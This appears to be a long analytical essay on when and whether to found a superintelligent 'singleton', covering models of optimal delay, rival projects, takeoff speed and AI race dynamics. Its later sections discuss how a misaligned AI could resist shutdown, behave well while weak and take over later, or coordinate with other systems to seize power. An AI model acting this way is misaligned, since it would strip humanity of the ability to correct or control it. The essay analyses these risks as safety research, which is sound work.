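In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers longer lives the main benefit. He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the patient will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

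Bostrom adopts a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal analysis, which includes future generations, for later work that he says may never get done. His results depend on this restriction, and reaching a conclusion about existential risk would require different inputs.

He first compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect around 1,400 years. Launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x)·1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

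The threshold is also sensitive to the discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's medium case, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones and the present 40 are worth about 18, so the threshold falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, his mathematics closely resembles Binder's, but the annual death rate, m₀ = 1/40, replaces the extinction hazard. The risk to accept is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₁ = 1/1,400 is the annual death rate after success and k is the annual rate at which safety improves. If k is 10 per cent, the risk to accept is about 19 per cent, compared with Binder's 1 per cent for an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from using the chance that an average person dies this year instead of the chance that humanity does.

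The delays below come from Bostrom's model without discounting.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | about 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(This table has 31 years where Bostrom's has 14.3, which is a misprint. A reader found it by reproducing the calculations, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.) Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. They are shorter when it improves very fast, because the work is soon done, or when it hardly improves, because waiting achieves little.

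Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. This rises to 11.3 with 3 per cent discounting, drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if people value each additional year somewhat less than the one before. He concludes that the basic result is robust, which is true in this case. But if the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, discounting alone changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a wait of 142 years.

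### When a pause does most good

In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the time until someone can build the system from a deliberate pause before its full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore recommends reaching the capability quickly and pausing briefly before using it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

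If the extinction hazard is 1 per cent a year, Binder's rule gives the same 1.3 years on this schedule. At 0.1 per cent it gives about 33 years, because even the final, slow phase of safety work removes more risk than waiting adds. Someone who cares about future generations can accept Bostrom's view of how safety research will go and still reject his short pause, unless the extinction hazard is very high.

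Bostrom thinks that systems just short of general intelligence could spread biological weapons or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. If the death rate doubled when the system became available, the 1.3-year pause would shrink to under seven months. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the pause, because people who expected to live longer anyway could be more patient.

Bostrom also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests expose very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing extends the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. Such tests can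 reveal something about the system but not how a rival government will react to it.

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the date, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause may be worse than none. A pause that comes too early can make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes that the rules exempt. If chips and algorithms keep improving meanwhile, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. Worldwide enforcement might also need a control apparatus that is itself close to a singleton and pushes the future in a totalitarian direction.

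Bostrom is more favourable to a front-runner that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a delay needs no enforcement, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A developer with a four-month lead can't take a 1.3-year pause unless its competitors pause too.

### Objections to the operation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, an admirer of Bostrom's earlier work, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to existing people a deniability clause that lets Bostrom promote haste and then disown it as the output of a calculation. He also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom also never mentions consent.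 Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly argues that the surgery analogy has a social planner decide about the operation without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom answers that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. He adds that he studies the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics and does not endorse it as the whole truth. This is a fair defence of the calculations. It is less convincing for the abstract, where Bostrom writes that developing superintelligence "is more like undergoing risky surgery" without limiting the claim to any standpoint.

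Another commenter, habryka, argues that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. An elixir with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working would have passed Bostrom's test if it promised 100,000 years of life, but not if it promised 1,400, for which the test requires about a 3 per cent chance of success.

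People need not be strict longtermists to reject a hasty launch, because even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the recommended delay. The reader who found the misprint reran the model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 to 6 per cent. These people would still expect to live for about a thousand years.

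### Rivals, repeated attempts and control

Binder and Bostrom both calculate as if one decision-maker had a hand on the switch. The founder of a singleton would usually have rivals, and it is possible to add one to Binder's model. Suppose that a rival launches first with a chance of λ per year, and that its launch ends badly with probability *q*. The risk to accept becomes

r* = (h + λq)/(h + λ + k).

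Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent and *k* and λ are both 10 per cent, though the value for λ is again made up. If the rival's risk stays at 20 per cent, the founder should accept a risk of about 10 per cent and wait six or seven years instead of 30. If the rival's risk stays at 50 per cent, the founder should accept a risk of 25 per cent, so a project whose risk starts at 20 per cent should launch immediately. A founder who considers the rival's victory as bad as extinction would accept a risk of 50 per cent.

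But if the rival's system is always exactly as safe as the founder's, and the founder doesn't mind who wins, the risk to accept goes back to about 1 per cent and the wait to 30 years. Rivalry shortens the wait only because each side thinks the other is more dangerous or that the other's victory would be worse. If two governments both think this, both will hurry, even if a neutral observer would rate their projects as equally safe.

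Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Binder allows for attempts that have no effect, provided that failure does little harm. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 45 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of no effect. If founders keep trying until an attempt succeeds or causes a catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The *r* in the timing rule should therefore be the risk of the whole series, including later attempts by other people.

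How long to wait also depends on who decides. In Bostrom's model with 10 per cent yearly progress, an average person should accept a risk of about 19 per cent, but an ageing ruler with ten years left to live should accept 48 per cent. A younger and more comfortable leadership might never launch. Bostrom notes that each new cohort could find its own reasons for delay. He thinks this is more worrying under a single dominant actor or an international body, because no competitor would force either to decide.

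Finally, neither model distinguishes a launch that benefits everyone from one that benefits only its owners. If only a tenth of humanity received the longer lives, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years and Bostrom's threshold would still be 77 per cent, even though the other nine tenths would face the risk and gain nothing. The commenter cousin_it fears a worse outcome, in which a system aligned with the powerful keeps everyone else in permanent servitude.

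Alignment research may do little to reduce dangers such as capture. Suppose that 5 points of the 20 per cent starting risk come from capture, that capture is as bad as extinction, and that only the other 15 points fall over time. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 28 years, almost the same as before. The risk at launch, however, is 6 per cent instead of 1. Further delay would reduce the 5 points from capture only if people used it to change who controls the project.

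## How takeoff speed and lead size decide who can contest the founding

Rivals can contest the founding of a singleton only while they are strong enough to interfere. How long that lasts depends on how fast the takeoff is, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, and on the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival. A lead can be measured in time, such as the four months a rival needs to build what the front-runner has today, or in capability, meaning how much better the front-runner's technology is now. The difference in capability decides who would win a fight or dictate a treaty, so a lead of a few months is dangerous to rivals only if it produces a large difference in capability.

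### From months to years of technology

If the rival stays the same number of months behind while progress accelerates, the conversion is a multiplication:

technological advantage = lead in time × speed-up of progress.

If the front-runner is four months ahead and progress speeds up tenfold, its technology is ahead of its rival's by 40 months of progress at the old pace, or about 3.3 years. With a hundredfold speed-up, the same four months equal about 33 years.

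Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses Eth and Davidson's estimate that software improvements had recently been doing as much for AI as doubling computing power every six months. At that pace, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.6 times the rival's computing power. In their scenarios, automating AI research makes software improve three to six times faster, and the same lead is then equivalent to having 4 to 16 times the rival's computing power. With a tenfold speed-up, it would be about 100 times. These speed-ups are much less certain than the six-month doubling because they are assumptions about a future in which AI does the research.

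In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how large a lead would be enough for world domination. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a soft takeoff, in which growth is continuous, many projects share in it, and the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Using the Elo rating system from chess, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which corresponds to about a 90 per cent chance of winning. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive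 strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo suggests that a project with an aligned system might use such an advantage only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, which would be a modest kind of protective singleton. By his standard, the four-month lead becomes large enough at a 90-fold speed-up, so it is much too small at tenfold and just large enough at a hundredfold.

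The figure of 30 years is open to dispute. Germany's army of 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and munitions in the economy of 1910. The United States failed to get the government it wanted in Afghanistan, despite a large technological advantage over enemies whose serious weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The figure also comes from countries that were already large, so it may not apply to the small teams that Christiano had in mind. Kokotajlo answers arguments from size with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and controlled the country within a few years.

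### Whether the lead survives the takeoff

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue, against a common objection, that a project can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them. Everybody can use the published ones, so the project with the largest hoard has access to the most ideas, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If more ideas also help a project find new ones faster, the gap widens.

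The front-runner then has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that would not become ten times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. But Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for a few years instead of several decades.

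His example contains an arithmetic error. In it, the front-runner's one-year lead narrows to six months during the takeoff, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But half a year multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years, and most of that range falls short of the 30 years he requires.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance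 then grows only slightly, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in a fraction of a second.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that two equally able projects find ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas they already have. Each makes a share *s* of its new ideas in-house and keeps them secret, while the rest come from a public pool. The public ideas reach both projects, so only the secret ones widen the gap. When the pace of progress has risen by a factor *g*, an initial lead of *L* months is worth

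L·g^s

months of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs L·g^(s−1) months to cover it. The table applies this to a lead of four months.

| Share of ideas made in-house | Advantage at 10 times the old pace | Time the rival then needs to cover it | Advantage at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 months | 4 months | 33 years |
| 50% | 13 months | 38 days | 40 months |
| 10% | 5 months | 15 days | 6 months |
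| 0% | 4 months | 12 days | 4 months |

The simple multiplication therefore holds only in the first row. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than time, and he conceded that it might. That would save only part of his original argument. The lead in ideas doesn't shrink, but a front-runner that relies mostly on public research turns its four-month lead into only five months, when it needed 30 years.

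Kokotajlo makes an exception for a front-runner that does much of the world's research itself. He thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. This fits his threshold if the takeoff produces a century's worth of progress in those years. If the company keeps its 30 per cent secret and everyone else shares the remaining 70, the others would lack 30 years' worth of technology. They would lack only ten years' worth if the company did 10 per cent of the research. In either case, they would rediscover some of what it hid.

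He also stands by his view that spying won't speed up as much as research, and thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones. But he withdrew his main argument and wrote that a strong automatic force works against such an advantage when many projects share in the takeoff.

### Close followers, trade and coalitions

People who cite Christiano usually expect other projects to remain only slightly behind the front-runner and to match it by forming coalitions. Christiano himself argues that a project loses money by hoarding valuable technology. It could sell the technology and spend the money on computers, energy and other people's inventions. If it refuses to sell, it grows more slowly than competitors that trade with one another.

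Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company can fund a secretive project for years, as DeepMind's parent was doing in 2019 at about a billion dollars a year. This is harder when the economy grows very fast, because investors who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor three years later unless the project has been selling its technology. A government can do it more easily because it can tax the growing economy and put the money into one secret project.

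A company can sell a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms. AI is harder to protect because, as Forethought points out, a rival can train its own models on the output it buys. Announcements can also help competitors. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. This made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. If current leads are only a few months, as Bostrom estimates, one such disclosure could erase much of a lead.

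A coalition would have to share research among its members while keeping it from the front-runner, which could otherwise use the coalition's discoveries as well as its own. Kokotajlo thinks this is difficult because a large alliance contains many people who might leak or sell secrets. He also thinks AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder for an alliance to organise than a trade embargo. Christiano instead expects computing power, energy and data to matter more. If he is right, a coalition has an easier task, because it can pool data centres and power stations without first merging its research teams.

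The result could be two nearly equal blocs, neither able to found a singleton without the other's consent or a war. A coalition could also grow strong enough to dominate. Kokotajlo notes that a successful coalition is just another project, so the alliance that blocks one founding may be able to attempt its own.

Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about companies. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government from within, through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, rather than fighting the United States. The company would then control the country's lead.

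### Whether one country could outgrow the others

On Forethought's economic route, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. To show how a single country might get that far, Forethought cites Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

We can use the earlier growth equation to estimate when the rivals would lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading bloc starts with 60 per cent of output, that the two blocs don't trade or copy each other, and that the leader's growth would reach the equation's infinite endpoint after 20 years. The leader's share is 75 per cent after 15 years, 90 per cent after almost 19 years, and 99 per cent about a month before the end. The trailing bloc is still a serious power for most of the period, then becomes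 economically negligible in little more than a year. Its government would have a long warning but might not be very alarmed by the early figures.

No country can just stop trading at the outset. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest, and it could threaten such a break to negotiate better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If its output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the lost growth. The leader's early dependence on trade gives suppliers some power while its lead is short, since a company like ASML could refuse to cooperate, wait six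 months and deal with the runner-up.

Copying is a bigger obstacle, and Forethought describes how it might happen even if no secrets leaked from the United States. The United States would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere. American companies would earn the most by having their AI systems instruct workers in, say, Germany on how to build robots in existing factories. If several AI companies competed for this business, much of the profit could go to the Germans. Those robots would build more robots, and the new industry would grow outside the United States. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales, and those customers might turn to China.

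Members of a leading bloc may also fear that the rest of the bloc will later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought considers this a limited concern because a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

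Space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that claimed the solar system's resources while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others had matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. If it couldn't, space would preserve its advantage without increasing it.

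A company would need even faster growth. Forethought supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, its factories and robots would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI arrives, which would be far too slow. In a later note, Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible if AI software has improved itself a great deal before the industrial expansion begins.

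This route depends on human-level AI greatly accelerating economic growth, which most economists don't expect, as Forethought acknowledges. Forethought also sets aside military intervention, so its analysis identifies only when rivals could no longer compete economically, and they would probably act before then.

### RAND's model of lasting leads

Sytsma's report examines when a head start in AI fades and when it compounds. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one where the leader's gains widen the gap faster than the follower can respond. Such an advantage doesn't necessarily give the leader the power to coerce, since a much richer country might still be unable to defeat a poorer one that has nuclear weapons.

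The model tracks a leading and a following bloc through gaps in the quality of their AI, the extent to which they use it and the hardware they own. The leader first enjoys an advantage from outside the model. When that has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the quality gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*, both on a logarithmic scale, change at the rates

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z.

Here β is how much a bloc learns from using its AI, and ρ is how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. A negative λ means the gap tends to close through imitation. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the gaps close as long as λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ.

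For example, if both λs are −0.2 a year, each gap on its own halves in about three and a half years. Two equal gaps together halve about every seven years if β and ρ are both 0.1, but double about every seven years if β and ρ are both 0.3, even though the follower imitates as hard as before. A lead can therefore last without an intelligence explosion.

Scarce hardware makes a second route possible. The shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which at first helps the follower. But the leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres, use more AI, learn from that use and earn even more. Slow investment delays this process but usually doesn't stop it.

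Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values for most of the parameters and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A head start is the time during which the leader has an outside advantage, and the follower may not be that many months behind when it ends. For every head start length, the gap eventually closed in only about 20 to 24 per cent of runs. The length had more effect on how extreme the gap became in the other runs. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a two-year one.

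These percentages are not probabilities that one country will dominate, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive λ₁ and, by assumption, an intelligence explosion. Those runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap, which implies that nearly 80 per cent of runs with an intelligence explosion reached it, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. In the model, reaching that gap depends mainly on whether a lead in AI speeds up AI research enough to overcome imitation.

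The evidence on that question bears on the model's upper limit of 0.5. Sytsma starts from software doubling every six months and assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains exclusive to the leader. Together these give about 0.53. If only a tenth remained exclusive, the limit would be about 0.21, and if everything leaked, there would be no self-reinforcing lead between the blocs. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity, although Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about this number.

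The report also tests policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The more forceful one restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows the expansion of its hardware. Without an intelligence explosion, a strong version prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it prevents only about 12 per cent of these gaps and delays the others by a little over a year on average. A policy aimed at the leader's sales in other countries does much worse in both cases. Acting earlier helps, but with an intelligence explosion, even strong early restrictions prevent only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps.

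This weakness comes partly from the size of the modelled policies. The strong restrictions lower λ₁ by 0.06, which is too little to cancel an intelligence explosion with a λ₁ of 0.3 or 0.5. The model leaves out much larger shocks, such as bombing the leader's data centres, as well as alliances, misaligned systems and most changes in how institutions behave. It supports the conclusion that late economic pressure would probably fail against a self-reinforcing lead, but a rival that learns this might turn to force.

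### How long rivals and founders have

Even with an intelligence explosion, the leaders in Sytsma's analysis took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as their followers. A military or technical advantage could arrive much sooner, because a new weapon doesn't have to transform the whole economy first. Suppose a hostile government needs six months to notice a dangerous project, agree on a response and carry it out. A three-month takeoff would be over before it could act, but a five-year takeoff would give it time to try sanctions, negotiate, build up its own project and still attack.

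A short takeoff also limits the founders. A six-month programme of tests doesn't fit into a three-month takeoff, and legislators or outside inspectors would have no time to react to the results. If the front-runner pauses alone, the pause can last only as long as its lead. By the earlier calculation, that could be four months if it develops all its ideas in-house and two weeks if it depends mostly on public research.

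| Takeoff and lead | Rivals' chance to attack or bargain | Time for testing and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a large lead | Very little time | Little, unless the front-runner uses its lead to slow down |
| Fast, with a small lead | Little time, but rivals may finish almost together | Almost none |
| Slow, with a large lead | Years, though from a weakening position | Years, with room to pause |
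| Slow, with a small lead | Years, with nearly equal strength | Years in total, but a long pause lets a rival pass |

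## The chance that the founding system is misaligned, and how racing raises it

Founders need time to test a protective singleton because it must have enough power to overrule everyone, including them. A company can withdraw an ordinary AI product that misbehaves, but a singleton with the wrong goals could stop anyone from switching it off.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a point at which an AI system may become able to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. People would then be safe only if the system chose not to take over, whereas before no system could. Carlsmith treats this as the "first critical try" at alignment, and warns that people won't necessarily know when it is happening.

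Carlsmith concludes that no single AI system should ever be in this position, and that the rest of the world should stay strong enough to resist any one system. Founding a protective singleton means deliberately creating the situation he wants to avoid.

Misalignment is also a risk in a world with many superintelligent systems. People might need some of the systems to restrain others, and all of them could overpower humanity if they coordinated. They might do so even without coordinating, if a war or another crisis gave many of them a reason to seize power at about the same time. Still, this would take several misaligned systems, whereas one is enough in a singleton. Having several systems adds less safety the more alike they are, and systems trained in the same way may share the same flaw.

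### Why tests may not be enough

Having only one attempt isn't always dangerous. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but the chance is tiny. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, after practising under similar conditions with less at stake. The dispute is about whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to a superintelligent one for practice on them to prepare people for it.

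Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, thinks they are not. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that people can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if the experiment failed. A system that reasons well would know whether it could win against humans, so its good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do with more power, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would handle a billion honestly.

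Yudkowsky also doubts that founders could rely on correcting the system later. His example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which could receive new software by radio. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so no correction could reach the lander. An error in a singleton could similarly disable whatever its founders had built to correct errors.

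Commenters on Yudkowsky's post object that analogies can't show how much researchers will learn from weaker systems. One calls this a quantitative disagreement that the post doesn't settle. Another notes that a country also gets only one attempt at a war for survival, yet one side often wins, so having a single attempt doesn't by itself imply a low chance of success. Carlsmith expects researchers to learn from failures that don't destroy humanity, such as AI systems being caught trying to take over. Yudkowsky's defenders agree that researchers would learn something from such failures but doubt that they would learn enough.

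Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early general AI concentrate on safeguards that let them notice and correct a misaligned model, rather than depend on getting alignment right the first time. This could help founders before they hand over power. Afterwards it would work only if the system allowed it, which is a reason to delay the handover for as long as possible.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, founders would need about 300 independent tests with no failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real situation, which Yudkowsky denies.

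### Estimates of the risk

The most explicit estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divides the argument for concern into six premises and gives each a subjective probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
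| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

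The risk from founding a singleton should be higher than 5 per cent on these figures, because founders who are about to switch on a superintelligent system have already shown that such systems are possible and worth building. Without the first two premises, the product is about 10 per cent. The fifth premise allows a 60 per cent chance that the power-seeking stops short of disempowering humanity, but people could hardly contain a system that already had a singleton's powers. If its takeover were certain to succeed, the product would be about 25 per cent. This rough calculation may be too pessimistic, since Carlsmith's fourth premise covers every system that anyone deploys, while founding a singleton involves only one system, whose makers might be unusually careful.

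Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited living AI scientists, has given very different figures at different times. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes him as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. He offered both figures as personal judgements. The superforecasters in the tournament described earlier gave a much lower figure, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

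These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so averaging them would mean little. They also don't distinguish between a founding system built by a patient team with no competitors and one built at the end of a close race. Models of races can show how much difference racing might make, but not the underlying chance of misalignment.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

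A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is low, a weak team can easily win by cutting precautions.

The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that there are *n* teams and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s*·*e* more than letting a rival succeed. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

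s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if this is above 1. The teams are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
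|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous in every row. Adding teams does too, although this can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. For example, if μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

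In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Verifying an arms control agreement may therefore add risk, because inspectors may also reveal how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

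When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose that two teams are competing and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The leader can choose a safety level of up to

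s = Δ/e

without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6 and reduces the risk to 40 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution.

A race to found a singleton would probably involve high enmity, because a government that comes second might have to obey the winner forever, whereas a company that comes second in an ordinary market can still sell its product. The government could even consider obeying the winner worse than a disaster, which would put *e* above 1, a case the paper leaves out.

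The model assumes, too optimistically, that enough effort makes the AI completely safe. Suppose instead that even a team taking every precaution succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, and that all other chances of success shrink in the same proportion. The teams' incentives stay the same, but with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and full information, the chance of disaster rises from 42 to about 48 per cent. Ending the race would remove most of that risk but leave 10 per cent.

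The model may exaggerate the effect of racing, because some safety work also makes AI more useful, and a team that neglects it may fall behind. The danger shrinks if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 4, the risk is between 0 and 23 per cent, depending on what the teams know. Nobody has measured μ or enmity for real AI developers, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing one kind of race with another.

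### When two countries would both hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, model when governments would choose to race. Two countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misaligned AI.

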